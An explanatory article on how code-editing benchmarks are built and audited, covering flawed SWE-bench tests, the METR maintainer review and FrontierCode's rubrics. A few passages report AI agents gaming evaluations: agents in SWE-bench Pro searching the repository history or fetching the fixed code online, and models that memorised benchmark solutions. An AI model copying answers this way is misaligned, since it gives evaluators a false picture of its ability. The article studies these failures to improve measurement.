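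GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 per cent on the original SWE-bench to 33.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but that explains only part of the increase, because scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

The review removed a larger share of long tasks than of short ones. The developers estimated that about 22 per cent of the 1,699 sampled tasks, or roughly 377, would take more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as it could, but only 45 are in Verified. That is about one in eight, compared with nearly one in three for the whole sample. Large changes leave more decisions open, which makes it harder to write a description that covers everything the tests check.

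Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for Epoch AI, set the developers' time estimates against the size of the human fixes:

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not given |

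The estimates assume that the engineer already knows the project, and they may be too low. Brand and Denain mention a trial in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four issues from the shortest category. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole table, and the size of the fixes in Verified supports its general picture. Most tasks there need a change about as long as one in CanItEdit, but in a much bigger program.

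The tasks are also quite uniform. About 87 per cent are bug fixes, 9 per cent are feature requests and 4 per cent are refactoring. Django accounts for almost half of the tasks, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on its own. They estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks are faulty.

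### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on Verified was 80.9 per cent, up only six points in half a year. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

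They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of them, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

One narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. The issue asks for diagrams that show the types written in the code. The programmer who made the change chose the name `get_annotation` for a new helper function, and the new tests import it by that name. A correct solution that names its helper differently crashes the test file before any test runs. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to screen out tests that rely on names introduced in the solution, but this task passed both their filter and the later human review.

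A task from sympy, an algebra library, shows the opposite fault. The pull request behind it fixed three separate issues with one function. The task description covers only the third issue, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the issue described and still failed.

The 59.4 per cent error rate applies only to these 138 problems, which o3 found hard. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500, and OpenAI didn't examine the other 362 in this audit. Even so, 16.4 per cent is well above Brand and Denain's estimate. They inspected 40 tasks that five leading systems had all failed, judged 14 of them invalid and extrapolated from there. OpenAI's figure is more reliable because OpenAI used more reviewers and a larger sample.

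The audit also looked for contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified, with up to 15 rounds to vary its approach. All three could reproduce details of some tasks:

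- GPT-5.2 received a short piece of one description and produced the exact condition that the human fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word and named the file and function it came from.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned details of the description and the complete fix.

GPT-5 had access to the solutions during this questioning and could have leaked them. OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed the published examples by hand. The exercise shows that the models had memorised some tasks, but doesn't measure how many points this added to their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks, worth 6.2 points, give a rough idea for GPT-5.2. The best score had risen by slightly less than that over the previous six months.

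OpenAI concluded that further gains on Verified mostly reflect how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

Scores have kept rising since then. Claude Fable 5 scored 95 per cent, which is 475 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI found 82 tasks faulty, leaving 418, so Claude Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. A capable model can sometimes guess what a narrow test requires, for instance by following the project's naming habits. It could also pass by remembering the solution, and there is no way to tell from the score alone which happened. Epoch AI still runs the benchmark and now labels it "Flawed".

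### SWE-bench Pro

All the tasks in SWE-bench and Verified are in Python. Multi-SWE-bench adds 1,632 tasks in seven other languages, including Java, Rust and C++. SWE-bench Multimodal covers visual software, where an issue may include a screenshot that the model has to interpret.

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the replacement for Verified, has larger tasks and more languages. Deng and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released it in September 2025. Its tasks come from 41 projects, mainly in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The benchmark excludes fixes of fewer than ten lines, and the average human fix changes 107 lines in 4.1 files.

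They tried to prevent contamination in two ways. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public and 858 are secret, all from projects with "copyleft" licences. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, which might discourage companies from training on the code. The remaining 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from start-ups. Using private code is much the stronger protection, since a licence doesn't stop anyone from downloading public code.

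People rewrote each description and added a list of requirements to avoid the unfair tests of the earlier versions. The model also receives any particular names that the tests depend on. One task is to make Open Library, an online catalogue of books, look up missing information in Google Books. The requirements include that a function called `stage_from_google_books` must do this, and that the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns several matches.

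GPT-5 solved 25.9 per cent of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4 per cent without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests that reject valid solutions when their names don't match the ones the tests use. But the requirements also settle many design questions, so the model has less to work out than a programmer who starts from the original issue.

In the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on the public tasks, solving 43.6 per cent to GPT-5's 41.8 per cent. GPT-5 solved only 15.7 per cent of the tasks on private code. This may be because unfamiliar code is harder for models, or because the start-ups' tasks are more difficult.

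Scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, according to OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The rise looks steeper than it was because the 23.3 per cent came from GPT-5 at medium effort, in runs with a cost limit of two dollars. Such a limit can greatly lower a model's score. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6 per cent of the tasks with it and 42.7 per cent in the main results.

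*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared one day after OpenAI's recommendation and long before this audit. It reports a check of 100 random tasks, made with help from Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested change. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. Another task comes from the Flipt project, whose programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" work like "is one of". They later corrected this, but the benchmark kept the old tests, so a solution passes only if it treats "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159, 4" as false.

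OpenAI's own audit had a similar result. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated them, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the public set). Five engineers reviewed each task separately and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an Open Library task whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

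The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The remaining broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, have faults that can make a good solution fail. A score of 80.3 per cent must therefore include some tasks that a model could pass only by guessing, remembering or looking up the answer.

Some agents looked up the human fix. A project's repository normally includes a record of all its changes, and in SWE-bench Pro that record could contain the fix. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), documents agents that searched this record or tried to fetch the corrected code from the internet. CAIS hid the record and blocked access to GitHub. With these precautions and the same simple scaffold for all models, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 solved 50.5 per cent.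 GPT-5.4 reached 54.7 per cent with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Switching to Codex raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, by almost 15 percentage points.

Copying also led Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, to drop SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026. After the firm replaced it with another benchmark, Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8. The current index, described in the firm's *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, contains no version of SWE-bench and uses FrontierCode among other tests.

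In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of both audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Without those verdicts, nobody else can recalculate the scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra also points out that companies now quote results from private benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported a score of 73.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 on Expert-SWE but did not reveal what the test contains.

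### Tasks that engineers write for the purpose

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is roughly the type of benchmark that OpenAI had called for. Practising engineers wrote 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects in eleven languages. The requests are short, with a median of 148 words, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. A solution can earn partial credit, unless it has a fault that would make a maintainer refuse it. Before release, Pigott checked that the reference solution earns full marks and that an unchanged project earns none. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also has to correctly classify deliberately lazy or deceptive solutions, as well as valid alternatives.

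Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 63.7, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five attempts. Pigott chose the tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the scores don't measure how often these models would fail at ordinary work. The scores do separate the leading models, which SWE-bench Verified no longer does reliably. Pigott has published 24 of the tasks and kept 76 secret to limit contamination.

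## How can tests tell a good edit from a bad one?

Tests for an edit have to show that the requested change is there and that everything else still works. A new function usually needs only the first check, because no other code depends on it yet.

Even showing that code does what someone asked is harder than it looks, for both new code and edits. The best-known evidence comes from code generation.

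### Wrong code that passes

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* introduced EvalPlus, a program that adds tests to existing benchmarks. The paper's opening example is a HumanEval problem that asks for the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's answer had the same fault as this shorter version:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
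    return list(set(shared))
```

The function sorts the elements that two lists share and then puts them into a set, which doesn't preserve their order. Small numbers often come out of a Python set in ascending order, so the function passes HumanEval's tests, including one where the answer is [2, 3]. But if both lists are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

To find inputs like this, EvalPlus first prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution to generate about 30 difficult inputs per problem. It then spends up to an hour altering them at random, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to produce about a thousand more. EvalPlus runs the reference solution on each input and compares its result with the model's, so nobody has to work out the correct results by hand. For 83 of the 164 problems, the researchers also wrote down what counts as a valid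 input, so that models don't lose marks on invalid ones. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.

This method needs correct reference solutions, and 18 of HumanEval's were faulty. One of them checks whether a date is valid, but a missing pair of brackets makes it reject the 31st of every month. None of the original tests exposed the mistake. The researchers rewrote all the reference solutions before using them.

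Nearly every model scored lower with the extended tests. GPT-4 solved 145 of the 164 problems with the original tests and 125 with the extended ones. The largest drop for any model, relative to its old score, was 28.9 per cent for pass@100 and 19.3 per cent for pass@1 estimated from many sampled answers.

The extended tests also changed the ranking. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, solved 117 problems to ChatGPT's 120 with the original tests, but 110 to ChatGPT's 104 with the extended ones. This shows that weak tests can miss more mistakes in one model's answers than in another's. It doesn't prove that Phind-CodeLlama was the better model, because a lead of six problems could easily be luck.

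The researchers also looked for a smaller set of tests that would work almost as well. They selected tests from the extended set in several ways and added them to HumanEval's own. One way used coverage, another used artificial bugs (small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing `<` with `<=`), and a third used wrong answers from other models. The table shows how many of GPT-4's 20 newly exposed mistakes each selection caught.

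| Selection of tests | Tests per problem | GPT-4 mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Run every branch that the full set runs | 11.3 | 4 of 20 |
| Catch every artificial bug that the full set catches | 11.4 | 9 of 20 |
| Catch other models' wrong answers | 13.8 | 16 of 20 |
| All three combined | 16.1 | 17 of 20 |
| Full set | 764 | 20 of 20 |

Tests chosen for coverage alone missed four out of five mistakes.

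### Running the tests on the old code

One advantage of editing benchmarks is that their builders can check that the tests reject the original code. For CanItEdit, Cassano and colleagues used a script that accepted a problem's tests only if the original program failed at least one of them, the reference solution passed them all, and the tests ran every line of the reference solution.

This rule stops a model from scoring by returning the code unchanged, but it doesn't ensure that the tests protect the program's old behaviour. Suppose the earlier `remove_Occ` function has only two tests. One expects "helollol" after removing "l" from "hellolloll", and the other expects "cat" to stay the same when the program tries to remove "z". The old function fails on "hellolloll", and the corrected function passes both tests, which together run all of its lines. The tests therefore satisfy CanItEdit's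 rule. But the following edit also passes them:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch):
    if ch not in s:
        return s
    s = s.replace(ch, "", 1)
    k = s.rindex(ch)
    return s[:k] + s[k+1:]
```

This version deletes the first occurrence and then searches the rest of the string for the last one. If the character occurs only once, the search finds nothing and the function crashes. Removing "c" from "cat" used to give "at" and now gives an error. A third test would catch this if someone thought to write it.

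Checking that an edit preserves old behaviour is easier in SWE-bench, because its projects already had tests for much of that behaviour. People who create small editing tasks usually have to write such tests themselves.

### A separate test for each change

When a request has several parts, a single pass-or-fail result doesn't show which part went wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each of the 523 changes in AdaptEval at least one test of its own, which should pass only if the model made that change correctly. Other tests check the function as a whole. Most of the original projects had no tests for these functions, and the few existing tests weren't thorough enough, so the team wrote 1,079 by hand.

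In one task, the developer added an optional parameter, `chunk_size`, to a function that reads data in pieces, and passed its value to `iter_content`, the command that does the reading. One test checks that the parameter is in the right place and has the right default value. Another replaces the real data source with a mock, a stand-in that records how the program uses it, then calls the function with a chunk size of 4,096 and checks whether `iter_content` received that number. A model that adds the parameter but doesn't pass its value on gets credit for one of the two changes.

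Given the stepwise instructions and the surrounding code, GPT-4o solved 59 per cent of the tasks but made 72 per cent of the individual changes correctly. It did best on changes to a function's name, parameters and other outward features (87 per cent), less well on refactoring (72 per cent) and worst on changes to a function's logic (65 per cent).

Separate tests are especially useful for refactoring, which has no natural fail-to-pass test. They can check the code for a renamed variable or a new type label, but this is fair only if the instructions specify exactly what to write.

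### Code that nobody asked for

An answer can pass every test and still contain code the task didn't need. CanItEdit measures this in passing answers with ExcessCode, the percentage of changed lines that the tests never run. The tests run every line of the reference solution, so a changed line they don't run is probably unnecessary.

The reported values are small. With detailed instructions, GPT-4 scored 0.15 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.47. Cassano and colleagues call the measure a fraction, but some values are above 1, so they must be percentages. The highest value in the main comparison is 2.79, for a small DeepSeekCoder model, with a standard error of 2.29. Most differences between models are therefore too uncertain to interpret. The formula in the paper's appendix divides by all the lines in a comparison of the two versions, including unchanged ones, so the published figures are too low if they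 come from that formula.

ExcessCode also doesn't count unnecessary code that the tests run. A model could rewrite a whole function for no reason and still get the best score, zero, as long as the tests run every new line.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measure the size of the edit instead. They inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so the smallest repair is to reverse those changes. They count the tokens (here names, operators and other small units of code) that the model inserted, deleted or replaced, and divide this by the length of the longer version. They then subtract the same figure for the smallest repair. Suppose a function has 50 tokens and one is wrong. The smallest repair changes 1/50 of the function, or 0.02. A model that replaces 11 tokens changes 0.22, so its excess is 0.20.

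The average excess for leading models was about that high, at 0.195, even though it counts only repairs that passed the tests. In one case, the smallest repair changed one line. GPT-5.4's repair passed the same five tests but deleted five lines and inserted 60, including checks for unusual input that no test required.

The measure agrees well with human opinion. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs, and in 95 per cent of the pairs where a majority agreed, they found the repair with the lower excess easier to review. But a large edit isn't always bad. In a review of 100 passing repairs with a high excess, Zhu and colleagues found that about 18 per cent of the clear cases were valid alternative fixes. The measure also depends on knowing the smallest correct change, which is much harder to define for a new feature than for an inserted bug.

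### Making a correct program faster

In CodeEditorBench, Guo and colleagues score optimisations with a formula called OptScore, which they apply to answers that pass all the tests:

time saving = (old time − new time) / old time

memory saving = (old memory − new memory) / old memory

OptScore = the average of the two savings, or 0 if the average is negative

Suppose an edit cuts running time by 20 per cent and raises memory use by 10 per cent. The savings are 0.20 and −0.10, so the OptScore is 0.05. An edit that fails a test scores 0.

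The formula gives losses more weight than gains, because a saving can't exceed 1 but a loss has no limit. If a program runs in half the time but uses twice the memory, the savings are 0.5 and −1. The average is negative and the score is 0, although many users would accept that trade.

Chance can also produce a positive score. Guo and colleagues measured each new program only twice, and running times vary slightly between runs. A model that returns the program unchanged gains a few points if its copy happens to run faster and loses nothing if it runs slower. A notable share of the answers were such copies. Average scores on the filtered set were only 0.011 for GPT-4 and 0.060 for the best model, so even small random gains could affect the ranking.

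### How thorough are the tests?

*Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) audited CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, partly by running all their tests and recording which lines of code the tests reached. For EDIT-Bench, it used the 108 original problems without the translations.

| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median coverage of the whole file | 100% | 40% |
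| Published check that the original code fails | Yes | No |

Fourteen of the EDIT-Bench problems have only one test. One reason for the difference from CanItEdit is that CanItEdit uses short programs designed together with their tests, while Chi and colleagues had to test long files that strangers had written for other purposes. Five programmers wrote the EDIT-Bench tests by hand, with instructions to allow for different solutions, and a second person reviewed each set. The team had first tried a coding agent, but it often wrote tests that searched the source code for particular text, despite instructions not to. When the team tried tests written entirely by agents, every model scored 0 per cent.

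Coverage of the whole file is low partly because the files are long and a small edit affects only a few lines. Coverage of the changed lines is much higher, with a median of 85.7 per cent. But of the 91 problems where the auditors could measure it, 39 were below 75 per cent, and in 11 the tests didn't run any of the changed lines.

Even that isn't always a fault. In 16 of the 39 problems, for example, the tests examine the program's text instead of running it. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur considered only four of the 39 sets of tests truly inadequate. In one of these, two tests have the same name. Python keeps only the later one, so the test that would have run the edited function never runs.

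The audit found a more widespread flaw in the check that everything else still works. Of the 39 problems with low coverage, 23 (59 per cent) have tests that would miss changes outside the part the developer wanted edited. In one problem, the model must add Dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training, and the tests count the Dropout layers in the finished network. A model could add these correctly but also change the size of the network's convolution kernels, the small windows through which it scans an image, and still pass. The model is prompted to edit only the highlighted section, but these tests can't show whether it did.

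The 59 per cent figure is less certain than the test counts because it comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6's assessment of what the tests would catch, based on reading them. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur describe manual checks only for the four sets of tests that the model had labelled inadequate. They acknowledge that inserting unwanted changes and seeing whether the tests fail would be a stronger method. The figure also leaves out the 52 problems with higher coverage, whose tests may or may not have the same weakness.

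EDIT-Bench's coverage figures may be too low. The benchmark doesn't publish reference solutions, so the auditors measured coverage on model answers that had passed all the tests. Any unnecessary lines in those answers that the tests didn't run lowered the figures. Coverage is also a coarse measure, as the EvalPlus experiment showed, so CanItEdit's tests may miss mistakes even with 100 per cent coverage.

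### Problems that no model can solve

None of the 40 models that Chi and colleagues tested solved 15 of the original EDIT-Bench problems. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur read the answers of the twelve best models to each of these and concluded that the benchmark was at fault in 11 cases. They describe eight of them individually:

| Problem | Why good answers fail |
|---|---|
| 39 | The tests set up stand-ins for missing libraries only after the program has already crashed without them |
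| 83 | The test environment lacks a file that the program needs |
| 126 | Complicated mocks break if an answer differs slightly from what they expect |
| 30 | A test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, but the sum is 7 |
| 8 | The instruction is a fragment of a title, and a test rejects the correct sum 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 4 |
| 53 | The tests look for one particular command in the source code and reject other ways of recording an error, including the one Python recommends |
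| 6 | The tests need to import the program, but it stops to wait for somebody to type something |
| 32 | The request uses a Chinese word that can mean "function" or "functionality", and the tests accept only a new function |

No answer can pass the tests for problems 39 and 83. In problem 30, seven of the twelve models failed because they gave the mathematically correct result. Problem 53 has the same kind of narrow test that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

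The other four problems were fair but difficult. In one, the model must make a program asynchronous, so that the program can do other work while it waits for a reply from the internet. Ten of the twelve models added the right keywords but kept a web request that still blocks the rest of the program. In another, the model must add a method called `save_table`. Five models deleted the existing `print_table` method while adding it, which is the kind of damage that tests of an edit need to catch.

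*SAFEdit* also reports faults in EDIT-Bench. It excluded 40 tasks, apparently eight original problems each in five languages, because of broken tests, missing software or results that changed between runs. Some of these problems may be among the 11 faulty ones in the audit.

If the 11 problems are impossible in all five languages, no model can score more than about 90 per cent on EDIT-Bench. Removing them would raise Claude Sonnet 4's score from 64.8 to about 72 per cent and every other model's score by the same proportion, so the ranking wouldn't change. Tests that reject good answers from some models and accept them from others could change the ranking, but the audit checked for wrongly rejected answers only among the problems that no model had solved.

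## Would a maintainer accept an edit that passes the tests?

A maintainer reviewing a pull request checks more than whether the code works. The change should do what the issue asks and little else. It should follow the project's style, use the project's existing functions instead of duplicating them, and include tests that would catch the bug if it came back. It should also be easy to maintain, because somebody may need to understand and change the code years from now.

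Suppose a programmer puts the correct version of the earlier `remove_Occ` function into a new function called `_remove_first_last`, and then writes this:

```python
def remove_Occ(s, ch, strict=True):
    if strict:
        return _remove_first_last(s, ch)
    return s.replace(ch, "")
```

The edit passes all the tests, because calls that don't mention `strict` now give the right result. But it keeps the old bug as an option that nobody asked for. The project would have to document this option, test it and keep it working in case someone starts to use it. Most maintainers would ask the programmer to remove the option.

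An answer to a HumanEval problem raises few of these concerns because it isn't part of a larger project. It has no house style to follow and no existing code to duplicate, and nobody will have to extend it. An edit becomes part of a program that other people maintain, and poor edits can make later ones harder. *How Code is Evaluated in Benchmarks*, a blog post by pakodas, describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements change. Redundant code grew in 90 per cent of the runs. In 80 per cent, more and more of the program's complexity ended up in a few very large functions. Asking the agents for clean code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline.

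### METR's review of passing patches

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to find out how often passing patches would satisfy a maintainer. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

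The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They decided whether to merge each patch (accept it into the project) or request changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. To make allowances for the models, METR removed leftover debugging files from their patches and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests.

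The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human fixes that their projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68 per cent of them. They rated 85 per cent of the 47 as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected fixes were close. Because a rejection in this study doesn't always mean that a patch was bad, METR divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50 per cent.

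On average, the models' merge rates were 34.9 percentage points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below afterwards. Together, these two gaps imply the following approximate averages:

| | AI attempts | Human fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Maintainers would merge | 23% | 68% |
| Adjusted merge rate | 33% | 100% |

The maintainers would have merged about two in five of the AI patches that passed the tests. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

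The 68 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human fixes, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 55 per cent, which would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points. That is still large. Minor final objections don't explain the whole gap either, because the models' scores were still only about half their test scores when METR counted every passing patch that was more than 80 per cent of the way to being mergeable.

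### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to resolve the issue. Poor quality includes long-winded code and code that ignores the project's standards.

Better tests could have caught many of the faults in the other two groups. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass and still break something the project's other tests cover. pakodas cites a study that ran the projects' full test suites on patches the benchmark had accepted and found that 7.2 to 8.4 per cent of the patches were broken.

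The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was hardly better. Maintainers rejected many of the extra passing patches for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. A higher test score can therefore mean that a model's patches are closer to acceptable, even if not many more of them would be merged.

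METR also used the reviews to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant passing the maintainers' review. Both figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks.

### What the study leaves open

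METR warns against concluding that the models couldn't write mergeable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a pull request after the maintainers comment on it. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. Writing those instructions or comments still takes a maintainer's time, so the result does show that a patch that passes the tests often leaves more work to do.

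The maintainers reviewed the patches without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request. They may also have recognised some of the human fixes from their own projects, which would bias the comparison against the models. The study had few reviewers. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but one person reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the larger gap reflects the project's standards or that reviewer's.

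METR counts patches that failed the tests as unmergeable, which may also bias its results. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a good patch. OpenAI's audit suggests that tests that reject good patches are more common than that, and 27 issues are too few to settle the matter. The models' true merge rates may therefore be somewhat higher than METR's estimates.

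The results apply to small edits, since the human fixes averaged about 17 lines. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier comparison of tests and manual review, used 18 much larger tasks, but its reviewers were METR's own staff. The newest model in the later study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Merge rates may have risen more slowly than test scores across the five models, but the evidence is weak and disappears when only models that led the field at their release are compared. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often maintainers would accept patches from the leading models of late 2026.

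### FrontierCode's blockers and weights

Asking maintainers to review every patch is too slow for a benchmark that people want to run on each new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which maintainers write down in advance what they would accept. The researchers work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models. The company therefore has a commercial interest in how people measure such products.

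The first version, from June 2026, has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote them, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The model receives a short description of the change and the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to work out the rest from the code.

Each task has a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. Some criteria are blockers, meaning faults that would make the maintainer refuse the change. These include wrong behaviour, but also poor performance or changes outside the permitted scope. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability. The score works like this:

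score = 0, if the solution fails any blocker

score = weight of the criteria it meets / weight of all criteria, otherwise

A solution that meets every blocker but misses one style criterion worth 10 points out of 100 scores 0.9. If it also fails one blocker, it scores 0. Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of solutions that meet every blocker.

FrontierCode checks the criteria in several ways:

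- **Tests the model wrote.** These must fail on the original code, like a benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests.
- **Scope.** A script checks which files changed and by how many lines. A language model can also check whether a change stays inside, say, one function.
- **Behaviour.** Ordinary tests check this, but a tool called mutagent first uses a language model to adapt them to the names and error messages in the solution. This could have prevented the fault in SWE-bench Verified's pylint task, where a differently named helper function crashed the tests. The risk is that the tool also adapts a test to a real mistake.
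- **Readability and fit.** A language model judges these against the maintainer's written criteria.

One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, shows what this adds. The model has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled warnings of several lines in this way:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
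std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it with care.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first version will write only half of the message to that file. The criterion is a blocker, so the first version scores 0.

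To test a rubric, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately lazy or wrong solution, and also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the first passes or the second fails, the rubric needs work. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check whether the rubric gives them different scores.

Lu and colleagues report Cognition's own figure of an 81 per cent lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) than in SWE-bench Pro. Elsewhere, the same post gives 81 per cent as the reduction in all grading errors, including good solutions that fail, so it's unclear which of the two the figure measures. Outsiders can't easily check the claim because Cognition keeps the tasks secret to avoid contamination.

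### Scores from version 1.0 to 2.0

In the best-known result from June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks. On all 150 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports a score of 29.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which came out the same month. The article gives 13.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, so its figures must also be for Diamond.

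Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains how version 1.1 deals with cheating: agents may use the internet for legitimate purposes, but a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its tasks come from 55 per cent more projects and now include security fixes and performance improvements. The average reference solution changes 89 per cent more lines than in version 1.1. Version 2.0 also has more criteria for thoroughness. For example, if an issue reports a bug that also exists in a similar part of the program, the model should fix it in both places.

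Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
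| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The scoring rule explains part of the fall. Tasks in version 2.0 have 43 per cent more blockers, and missing any one of them gives a score of zero. Suppose a model meets each blocker 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all of 10 blockers in 60 per cent of its attempts, but all of 14 in 49 per cent. A lower score on version 2.0 therefore doesn't mean that a model writes worse code than its earlier score suggested.

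The differences between models are more informative. The eight scores lie within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and spread over 28 points on version 2.0, so the new version separates the models much better. Cognition's SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth, which is some evidence that the company didn't design the new version to favor its product.

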